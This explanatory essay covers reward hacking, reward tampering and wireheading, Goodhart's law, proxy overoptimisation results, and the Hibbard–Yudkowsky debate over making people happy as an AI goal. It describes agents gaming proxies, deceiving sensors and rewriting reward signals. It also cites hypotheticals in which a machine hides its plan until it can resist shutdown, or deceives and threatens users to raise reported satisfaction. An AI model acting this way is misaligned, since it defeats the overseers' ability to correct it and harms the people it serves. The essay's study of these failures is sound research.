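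Suppose, similarly, that hitting a certain buoy in the boat race doubles the value of every target. If the designers put the buoy there as a bonus, a boat that hits it is playing well. If the buoy is a leftover testing switch, the boat is tampering with its reward function. The water, the buoy and the points are the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can identify tampering from the ordinary mathematical description of a game, which lists only states, actions and rewards. Somebody must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the agent may do to it.

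Interfering with the machinery is not always harmful either. A boat that wipes salt off its camera lens changes how it observes the world, but its designers would welcome that. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may wrongly include some cases where an agent improves its own observations.

Deceiving a sensor is the hardest case to classify. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describe tampering with the reward function's input as a kind of gaming, in which the agent gets reward through false input. Africa and Ting mention a robot hand that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as an ordinary reward hack, though the hand got its reward by making the camera's picture misleading, much like the boat with the screen.

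### Which faults a better rule can repair

Another commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, since a reward function that matches the real goal would fix both. That fix works for the boat in the lagoon, as long as the new function gives more reward for racing than for circling.

A better racing rule does not solve the problem if the boat can write on the wire. Suppose the wire can carry at most 100 points per step. A boat that controls it can get 100 points at every step, which no other policy can beat at any discount factor. Even under a perfect racing rule, racing could at best tie with this, and only if it also earned 100 points at every step. Africa and Ting prove more generally that if honest work always gets less than the maximum reward and the agent can always take control of the measurement, taking control is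 the better choice.

Deceiving the camera falls between gaming a reward and tampering with it. A reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input could give no reward to a boat that has just towed a screen into place. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, though they doubt that it would be practical. It could not prevent the agent from rewriting the reward function, because the original function can't lower the agent's reward once another has replaced it.

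| What the boat does | Fault | Would a better scoring rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for targets | Specification gaming | Yes, if it makes racing pay better |
| Rewrites the scoring program | Tampering with the function | No, the boat can replace the better rule too |
| Overwrites the number on the wire | Tampering with the signal | No, the number bypasses the rule |
| Shows the camera a false film | Tampering with the input | In principle, if the rule can detect the deception |
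| Threatens the judge | Feedback tampering | No, as long as the judge can change the rule |
| Heads for the red buoy | Goal misgeneralisation | No, the rule was already right |

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to prevent tampering indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. Tyler thinks that walling off a superintelligence's goals "seems destined to fail". Everitt and colleagues would rather design agents that have no reason to tamper. They point out that such an agent could still have a badly written reward function, and would then game it without tampering, like the agent that circles in the lagoon for points.

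### A superintelligence that maximises enjoyment

Yudkowsky's endlessly replayed level doesn't require tampering. A superintelligence that aims to maximise people's enjoyment could measure enjoyment accurately and choose that future without altering any counter, sensor or judge. If its designers gave it that goal, they made the same kind of mistake as whoever wrote the boat's scoring rule, because the goal covers too little of what they wanted. If they trained it on something broader and it came to aim only at enjoyment, the fault is goal misgeneralisation.

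The players may be wireheading even if the superintelligence is not. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real example of input tampering by humans, who use it partly to make their own reward systems respond as if they were somewhere more interesting. In Herbert Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* (1963), as summarised by The Next Web, intelligent machines built to maximise human happiness remove people's organs until only the pleasure centres remain. The machines pursue their goal exactly as their makers set it, and in doing so turn people into wireheads in the sense that applies to Olds's rats.

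Armstrong's point about the inspector applies here too. If the makers had wanted nothing but enjoyment, the machines would have given them what they asked for, and there would be no fault under any of these definitions. To explain what is wrong with such a future, one has to say what people value besides enjoyment.

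## Why a proxy fails when it is optimised hard

A goal that covers only part of what people want can still serve them well for a time. An agent often helps them by pursuing it a little, but may ruin the result by pursuing it as far as possible.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent can put up to 10 units of effort into scoring points and staying safe. The intended value is the product of the two, so neither is worth anything without the other, but the proxy measures only points. At first the agent puts 2 units into each and leaves 6 idle.

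| Stage | Points | Safety | Idle | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Half the idle effort in use | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| All the idle effort in use | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| One unit moved from safety | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Both units moved from safety | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

While the idle effort lasts, each extra point adds 2 to the intended value, and a designer who checked the proxy at this stage would find it tracked the value perfectly. Once the idle effort runs out, the agent can gain points only by taking effort from safety. Its goal is the same as before, but the ninth point lowers the value by 7, and the tenth by 9.

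The agent never finds the even split, which is worth 25, because adding to safety never raises its score.

### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this situation in general. In their model the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Raising an attribute uses resources from a shared budget, and lowering it frees them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the agent a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest.

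If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts, so the state would not be final. This is why safety ends at 0 in the worked example.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster. If safety could not fall below 2, the agent would stop at a value of 16. A further theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, then the agent will end up below any given level of utility, however poor, provided at least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. This holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

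Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality of engagement. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off, then falls below its starting level. The same happens when any other pair of attributes is used as the proxy.

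For illustration, if revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two attributes at 6, utility is 16. Using up the spare budget raises revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each and utility to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. Maximising the proxy then takes revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. The loss stops there because resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. The loss can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep falling and freeing resources.

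The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others. In practice, some attributes that a proxy omits help to raise the proxy. A racing boat has to stay afloat to hit targets, so an agent that maximises points will keep it afloat even without a direct reward for doing so, but only as well as scoring requires.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Could designers find a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question exact. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

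J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true result. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, which means that no improvement in the proxy can worsen the true result.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A proxy can also ignore differences in value by giving 1 point for every room. That is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then better for the owner than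 cleaning the other two rooms, yet scores lower.

The safe cases disappear once the robot may act at random. Under the earlier proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's true reward. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

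Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every standard environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second case, and people sometimes quote the result that way. The reason is similar to the robot's case. If the two rankings differ but neither reverses the other's order for any pair, some pair of policies must tie on one reward but not on the other. A small change in action probabilities can then break the tie in the wrong direction while leaving the other ranking intact. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness.

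The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in that case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that proof, which has to exclude some very small sets of policies. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with that ranking or reverses it. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists.

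These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often or how badly a proxy fails. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive, and argues for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true goal.

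### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The observation that a measure stops working once people make it a target is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Papers differ on who came up with the popular wording. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern in 1997, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits Hoskin in 1996.

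Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which the law operates.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | A case from a game |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes noise, so a high score is partly luck | A team signs whoever scored most in a single match |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the value in the usual range but not beyond it | More points mean better racing until the boat finds the lagoon |
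| Causal | The proxy and the value go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Good shots finish with bullets to spare, so an agent rewarded for spare bullets stops shooting |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy | Players lose on purpose so that the game gives them weaker opponents |

Smiles could fail as a proxy for happiness in the causal way, if a machine found a way to produce them directly.

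Regressional failure is the mildest. Suppose a player's score is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the skill to expect from a player with a given score:

expected skill = average skill + (score − average score) × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If skill and luck have equal variance, a player who scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. Higher scorers are still better players on average, so a team that picks by score will be no worse off, though it will be disappointed if it expects the player's skill to match the score.

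El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. A long tail makes harm more likely. If a rare bug in a game awards a million points, the top scorer among millions of players probably found the bug, so the score is weak evidence of skill. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) studies the same distinction without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

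The worked example with ten units of effort is an extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that these are harder to anticipate than regressional failures, because the behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful. A designer can estimate noise from ordinary games, but those games provide no data on a lagoon that nobody has visited.

### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

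Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more harm when trained on a flawed proxy. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

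| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
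| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of expected cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Some invented numbers show how this raises the average. If 20 cars travelling at 25 metres a second slow to 23 to let one more in, the average speed is 23. If the extra car stays on the slip road, it never finishes its journey, but the average is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8.

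Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a *phase transition*. Such transitions make a proxy hard to monitor, because results from smaller agents give little warning. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, even where optimising the proxy did harm. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each with one they trusted, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

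Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, which is evidence that a flawed proxy does not always fail. In Riverraid, larger agents that avoided shooting also flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points. But some found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

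### The rise and fall of a learned reward

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences using a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when answers are optimised too hard for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

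They then optimised against each proxy by two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The gold score R fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
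- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance.

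Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula, but best-of-n optimises gently, and choosing from 60 times as many answers raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at the best of about 1,400 answers and would not fall back to its starting value until the best of about 200 billion.

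Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data generally helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising movement away from the original model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Regressional failure, as in the formula for skill and luck, could explain why the gold score lagged behind the proxy, but not why it fell.

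Pan and colleagues found that a larger traffic network discovered a new trick, but Gao and colleagues' larger language model apparently did not. Their model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. However, they tried only two sizes, and they think neither model could have manipulated the proxy deliberately.

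The gold model also leaves out one source of error, since real people can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

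### Means mistaken for ends

A learned reward can also go wrong because people choose some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) shows how much harm can result when a learned reward mistakes a means for an end.

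The example has three states, which could be a waiting room, a gate and a treasure. At each step in the waiting room, the agent has a small chance ε of getting to the gate. It loses 1 point for standing at the gate. From there it can stay or go on to the treasure, which is worth M points and sends it back to the waiting room. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points for each step at the gate, because people like to see the agent get there. Going on to the treasure then earns about 1.03 proxy points per step, while standing at the gate for ever earns 5. The agent therefore stays at the gate, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

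Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result if the treasure is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. They also show how a common method of reward learning produces this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour and judge each clip partly by what it is likely to lead to, but the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. Given unlimited data on single steps, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as the reward.

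Marklund and colleagues' proxy rewards the agent again for every step it spends at the gate. The potential-based shaping described earlier avoids this problem by basing the extra reward on the change in score from one state to the next, so with no discounting an agent that stands still earns nothing extra.

They proved the theorem on slight confusion only for the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. But they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

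### Why most everyday proxies work tolerably

Most schools that use marks and most shops that use sales targets are not ruined by them. The theorems and experiments suggest that this is because people usually optimise these proxies weakly, and somebody corrects them when they start to do harm.

Optimising a proxy weakly can work better than ignoring it or optimising it hard. In the worked example, there are 66 ways to divide up to ten whole units between points and safety. Choosing one at random gives an average value of 7.5. Choosing at random from the 21 with the most points raises the average to 10, but choosing from the top 6 lowers it to 5.5, and taking the one with the most points gives 0. Skalse and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, agents designed to choose at random from the top options in roughly this way, as a possible alternative to maximising a reward.

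Limits on an agent's effort and reach also help. An agent that can add only 3 units of effort goes from 2 and 2 to 5 and 2, and the value rises from 4 to 10. An agent that cannot take anything from safety stops at a value of 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy matched to the true utility does no harm if the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, but they admit this is hard to arrange when nobody can list those attributes.

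The designers can do better still by correcting the proxy. When the agent has reached 8 points and 2 units of safety, another unit of safety is worth four times as much as another point, so they could switch the proxy to safety. The agent would then move through 7 and 3 (value 21) and 6 and 4 (24) to 5 and 5 (25), where they should stop it. If they checked again only after six moves, the agent would be at 2 and 8 and the value would be back to 16, and after eight moves the value would be 0.

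Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of correction keeps improving the result provided that people know which attributes matter most at the moment, the agent doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. Gao and colleagues calculate a similar benefit from collecting fresh human judgements during training. If their curve holds in each round, k rounds add βd log k to the final gold score, though the regressional part of the error remains.

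These conditions are least likely to hold when optimisation is strong. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices already make such failures worse. A superintelligence could search far beyond ordinary behaviour and change the world faster than people could respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy also depends on the agent letting people change its goal, but an agent that maximises its current proxy may score higher by preventing this.

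## Happiness as a machine's goal

A designer who distrusts points and sales figures might give a machine the goal of making people happy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed this in 2001. People have argued about his proposal ever since, partly because it is hard to say whether happiness is itself a proxy.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are always ambiguous, and worried that a superintelligence might search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He preferred to give machines values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest, as hunger and pain do in animals.

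In Hibbard's proposal, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this recogniser into more complex machines as their basic value. These machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. They would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as part of the reward. Hibbard described the resulting motive as unconditional love for all humans.

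Hibbard warned against reducing happiness to a single number such as the average. If three people score 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and the death of the unhappy one raises it to 8. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky criticised the plan in a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He asked whether a superintelligence with such a recogniser as its goal would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. If each picture took a million atoms, the atoms in a single human body would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ of them. If the recogniser counted each picture as even a faint smile, the pictures would score higher than any population of contented people made from the same atoms.

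He supported the point with a story that *Magical Categories* tells in full. Yudkowsky admits there that he never found its source and that it may not be true. In the story, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' tank pictures were all from cloudy days and their forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

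### The exchange of 2006

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued on public mailing lists in June 2006. Hibbard said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which tiny pictures would certainly not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

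In *Re: Two draft papers* on 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this misunderstood how the machine relates to its program. The recogniser is part of the machine, and the machine works to increase the recogniser's output, not to check it for faults. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers can't mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the output from a vast number of tiny smiles far outweighs the effect of a trainer's frown.

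Six days later, Yudkowsky separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A superintelligence can easily *discriminate* between a smiling person and a picture of a smile, since the two are different data. But it may not *classify* the picture as a bad example, because the data include no label for what the designers wanted.

Labelled examples can leave many possible rules open, even for very small images. A picture of two by two pixels, each black or white, has 16 possible forms, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the forms, 64 different rules still fit every label, because each of the other six forms could go either way. A picture of 256 by 256 such pixels has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible forms. A trainer can label hardly any of these, so the sorting of nearly all of them depends on how the learner generalises.

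This arithmetic shows that a wrong rule can fit the examples, but not that a good learner would choose one. Hibbard kept asking for a general argument that reinforcement learning must produce an unfriendly machine. Yudkowsky said his reasons were general, but he offered no proof.

On 7 June, Hibbard wrote that he no longer wanted a fixed recogniser. He referred Yudkowsky to a 2004 paper in which one learning process keeps updating its definition of happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another learns to produce happiness as the first defines it. He also listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas, including that the dead be given the lowest possible happiness score. If that score were 0, the death of the third person in the example above would lower the average from 6 to 5.3.

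Yudkowsky objected that these conditions change how the machine adds up happiness but leave open what it counts as happiness. He saw the same fault in the two-part design, where the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people understand each other because they broadly agree on classifications, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if agreement with humans reinforced its learning. He seems right about what the machine could learn, but he assumes that the designers have already given it the correct idea of "agreement" and of "humans", and Yudkowsky doubted that assumption.

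*Magical Categories* adds an objection that holds even if the recogniser accepts every real human smile and nothing else. A weak machine would have to please people to get smiles, but a superintelligence could wire their faces into permanent smiles and make copies. The goal would be wrong because a smile is only a sign of happiness.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard later found a different error in his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he concedes that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He regards the smiley-face argument as moot after this admission. The two problems are related, though, because in both the machine finds an easier way to get the same reading.

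Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* describes a replacement design with two stages. The first agent observes people and learns a model of the world, including what each person values, but its only action is to report the model. A second agent then acts, rating possible futures by the values people have now.

Suppose a woman now rates a varied life at 0.8 and a life of drugged contentment at 0.1, but the drug would make her rate the drugged life at 1. An agent that goes by her future rating will drug her, but one that goes by her present rating won't, because it gains nothing by changing her mind. Similarly, Hibbard fixes the list of people whose ratings count, so that the agent can't gain by creating new people who are easy to please.

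The design still depends on how well the ratings capture what the woman cares about. The agent gets them by letting its model of the present-day woman briefly explore a simulated future and then asking for a score. She might enjoy a short visit to a future that would be terrible to live in. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, also admits that nobody could compute the agent in practice, and calls his method of giving dissatisfied people more weight "a hack". He leaves open how people today would rate futures in which their own values have changed.

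### From a smile to a recorded minute

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, illustrates perverse instantiation with a series of goals, each of which seems to repair the one before.

| Goal | Perverse way to achieve it | What the goal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse people's faces in a permanent smile | Whether anyone is happy |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Whether anyone is happy |
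| Make us happy | Put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres | What people are happy about, and whether they agreed |
| Make us happy, where digital copies count as "us" | Repeat one minute of bliss for ever | Whether anything else ever happens |

The first repair rules out only one way of producing a smile, so the machine uses another. The third goal is an improvement because it specifies happiness rather than a sign of it. But people who ask for happiness usually imagine it coming from friends, work or good news, and the goal includes none of these.

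In the last case, the machine copies people's minds into computers, gives the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and records one minute of the resulting ecstasy. It then replays the recording over and over on fast computers. If the copies count as "us" and a repeated minute counts every time, this *bliss loop* produces far more happiness per unit of energy than any ordinary life could. An even more efficient machine might leave out memory, perception and everything else not needed for pleasure.

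A designer who tested such a machine early on might see nothing wrong. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* imagines one with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, so the sponsor grows more pleased as the machine becomes more capable. Then it works out how to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it can't yet resist being stopped, it may hide the plan until it can.

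Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine might know the sponsor did not mean this. But its goal, he writes, is "to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant", so it would use its knowledge of what they meant only to avoid being shut down.

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls the machine in such stories a "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" and thinks the stories are incoherent. He argues that a system that kept to its definition of happiness while everyone protested would be too insensitive to context to become superintelligent. The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a technology think tank, reports a related criticism that the problem arises only in a certain style of AI that nobody has to build. Danaher himself finds it hard to say how likely an outlandish possibility has to be before anyone should worry about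 it.

A commenter in the online reading group *Superintelligence 12* put the objection more simply. Suppose we tell a machine to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If it cannot understand the second part of the instruction, why expect it to understand "make ten paperclips"? This is a good objection to the view that machines will understand physical goals but not human ones. It is weaker against Bostrom, who accepts that the machine will understand what we mean but doubts that this will become its goal.

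### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

In 2006 nobody could test Hibbard's belief that a capable machine would learn the human consensus. Today's language models have learned much of that consensus from text. A model asked whether a sponsor who said "make me happy" meant electrodes in the brain will answer no and explain why.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's minds about part of the problem. On his reading, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be very hard to build any function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to being one. Barnett stressed that developers can put questions to the model and use its answers to train other systems, which is a stronger claim than that the model understands people.

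Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that a superintelligence would know what people value. They said the difficulty was getting those values into its preferences, not just its model of the world. The older texts give each side some support. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good", and language models have evidently learned many of those boundaries. But his email of 12 June 2006 had already accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile.

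Barnett's point goes beyond the claim that the machine knows, because knowledge can help create motivation. If a model can judge plans well, developers can use its scores to reward another system, and the plan to use electrodes would score badly. Whether this is safe depends partly on how hard the second system searches for plans that score well. Gao and colleagues' chatbot answers got worse by the gold standard while their proxy scores kept rising. Safety also depends on what the second system learns to pursue, which might be good plans, high scores from the judge, or something else that correlated with both in training.

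In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a related case against the older claim that human values are so intricate that a machine which misses one detail will ruin everything. Grace observed that nobody could write a full specification of a human face either, yet image generators learn from examples to draw convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose. A machine might learn values just as well, and small errors might then do only small harm.

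Critics answered that an image generator draws *typical* faces, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported experimental evidence for this difference in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They searched for images that a classifier would score highly and found some that look like static to people but that the network classified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. The networks did very well on ordinary photographs. This result is the nearest thing to a real case of molecular smileys, although the networks were far weaker than current models and could not check their own classifications.

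Language models have therefore weakened one part of Yudkowsky's objection, the claim that examples can't convey what people mean. Hibbard was closer to right about that than he seemed at the time. New technology will still raise questions that no existing text has settled, such as whether a digital copy on a loop is one of "us", and a maximiser has a strong incentive to seek out such cases. Chatbots mostly do what their users mean, which is evidence that training can connect understanding to behaviour in familiar situations, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a system able to outwit its judge.

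### User satisfaction as a reward

Hibbard's idea returned in a new form in 2025, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argued that AI systems will soon have learned most of what they can from human text and should learn from their own actions over months or years. They proposed basing rewards on measurable effects in the world, such as heart rate, exam results, profit or carbon dioxide levels, instead of on a person's opinion of an answer before its effects are known.

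A user might ask such an agent to improve her fitness. A neural network would choose relevant signals, perhaps her resting heart rate, hours of sleep and step count, and combine them into a reward for the agent. She would say from time to time how satisfied she was, and her feedback would adjust the network. If the agent made her walk all night to raise her step count, she would complain and the network would give steps less weight. Silver and Sutton suggest that the same process could correct an agent that was making too many paperclips, as soon as people showed concern and long before it used up the Earth's resources.

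Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable agent trained this way would care about the signals and not about the person. It could raise its user's reported satisfaction by deceiving or threatening her, and it could stop anyone from changing its reward. Byrnes thinks that people are kind to one another partly because evolution built social drives into the brain's reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine.

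Regular feedback deals with the walking problem, and it should work for many products as long as the user can see the harm and the agent can't control what she says. But it makes her satisfaction the final test, as Hibbard's two-part design of 2004 did with people's agreement. Silver and Sutton offer no answer for cases where it is easier for the agent to change the user's report, or the user, than to improve her health.

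### The case for pleasure

Everyone in these disputes so far treats happiness as part of what people want, or as a sign of it. *Hedonists* hold instead that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, so in their view a machine that accurately maximised pleasure would not be optimising a proxy.

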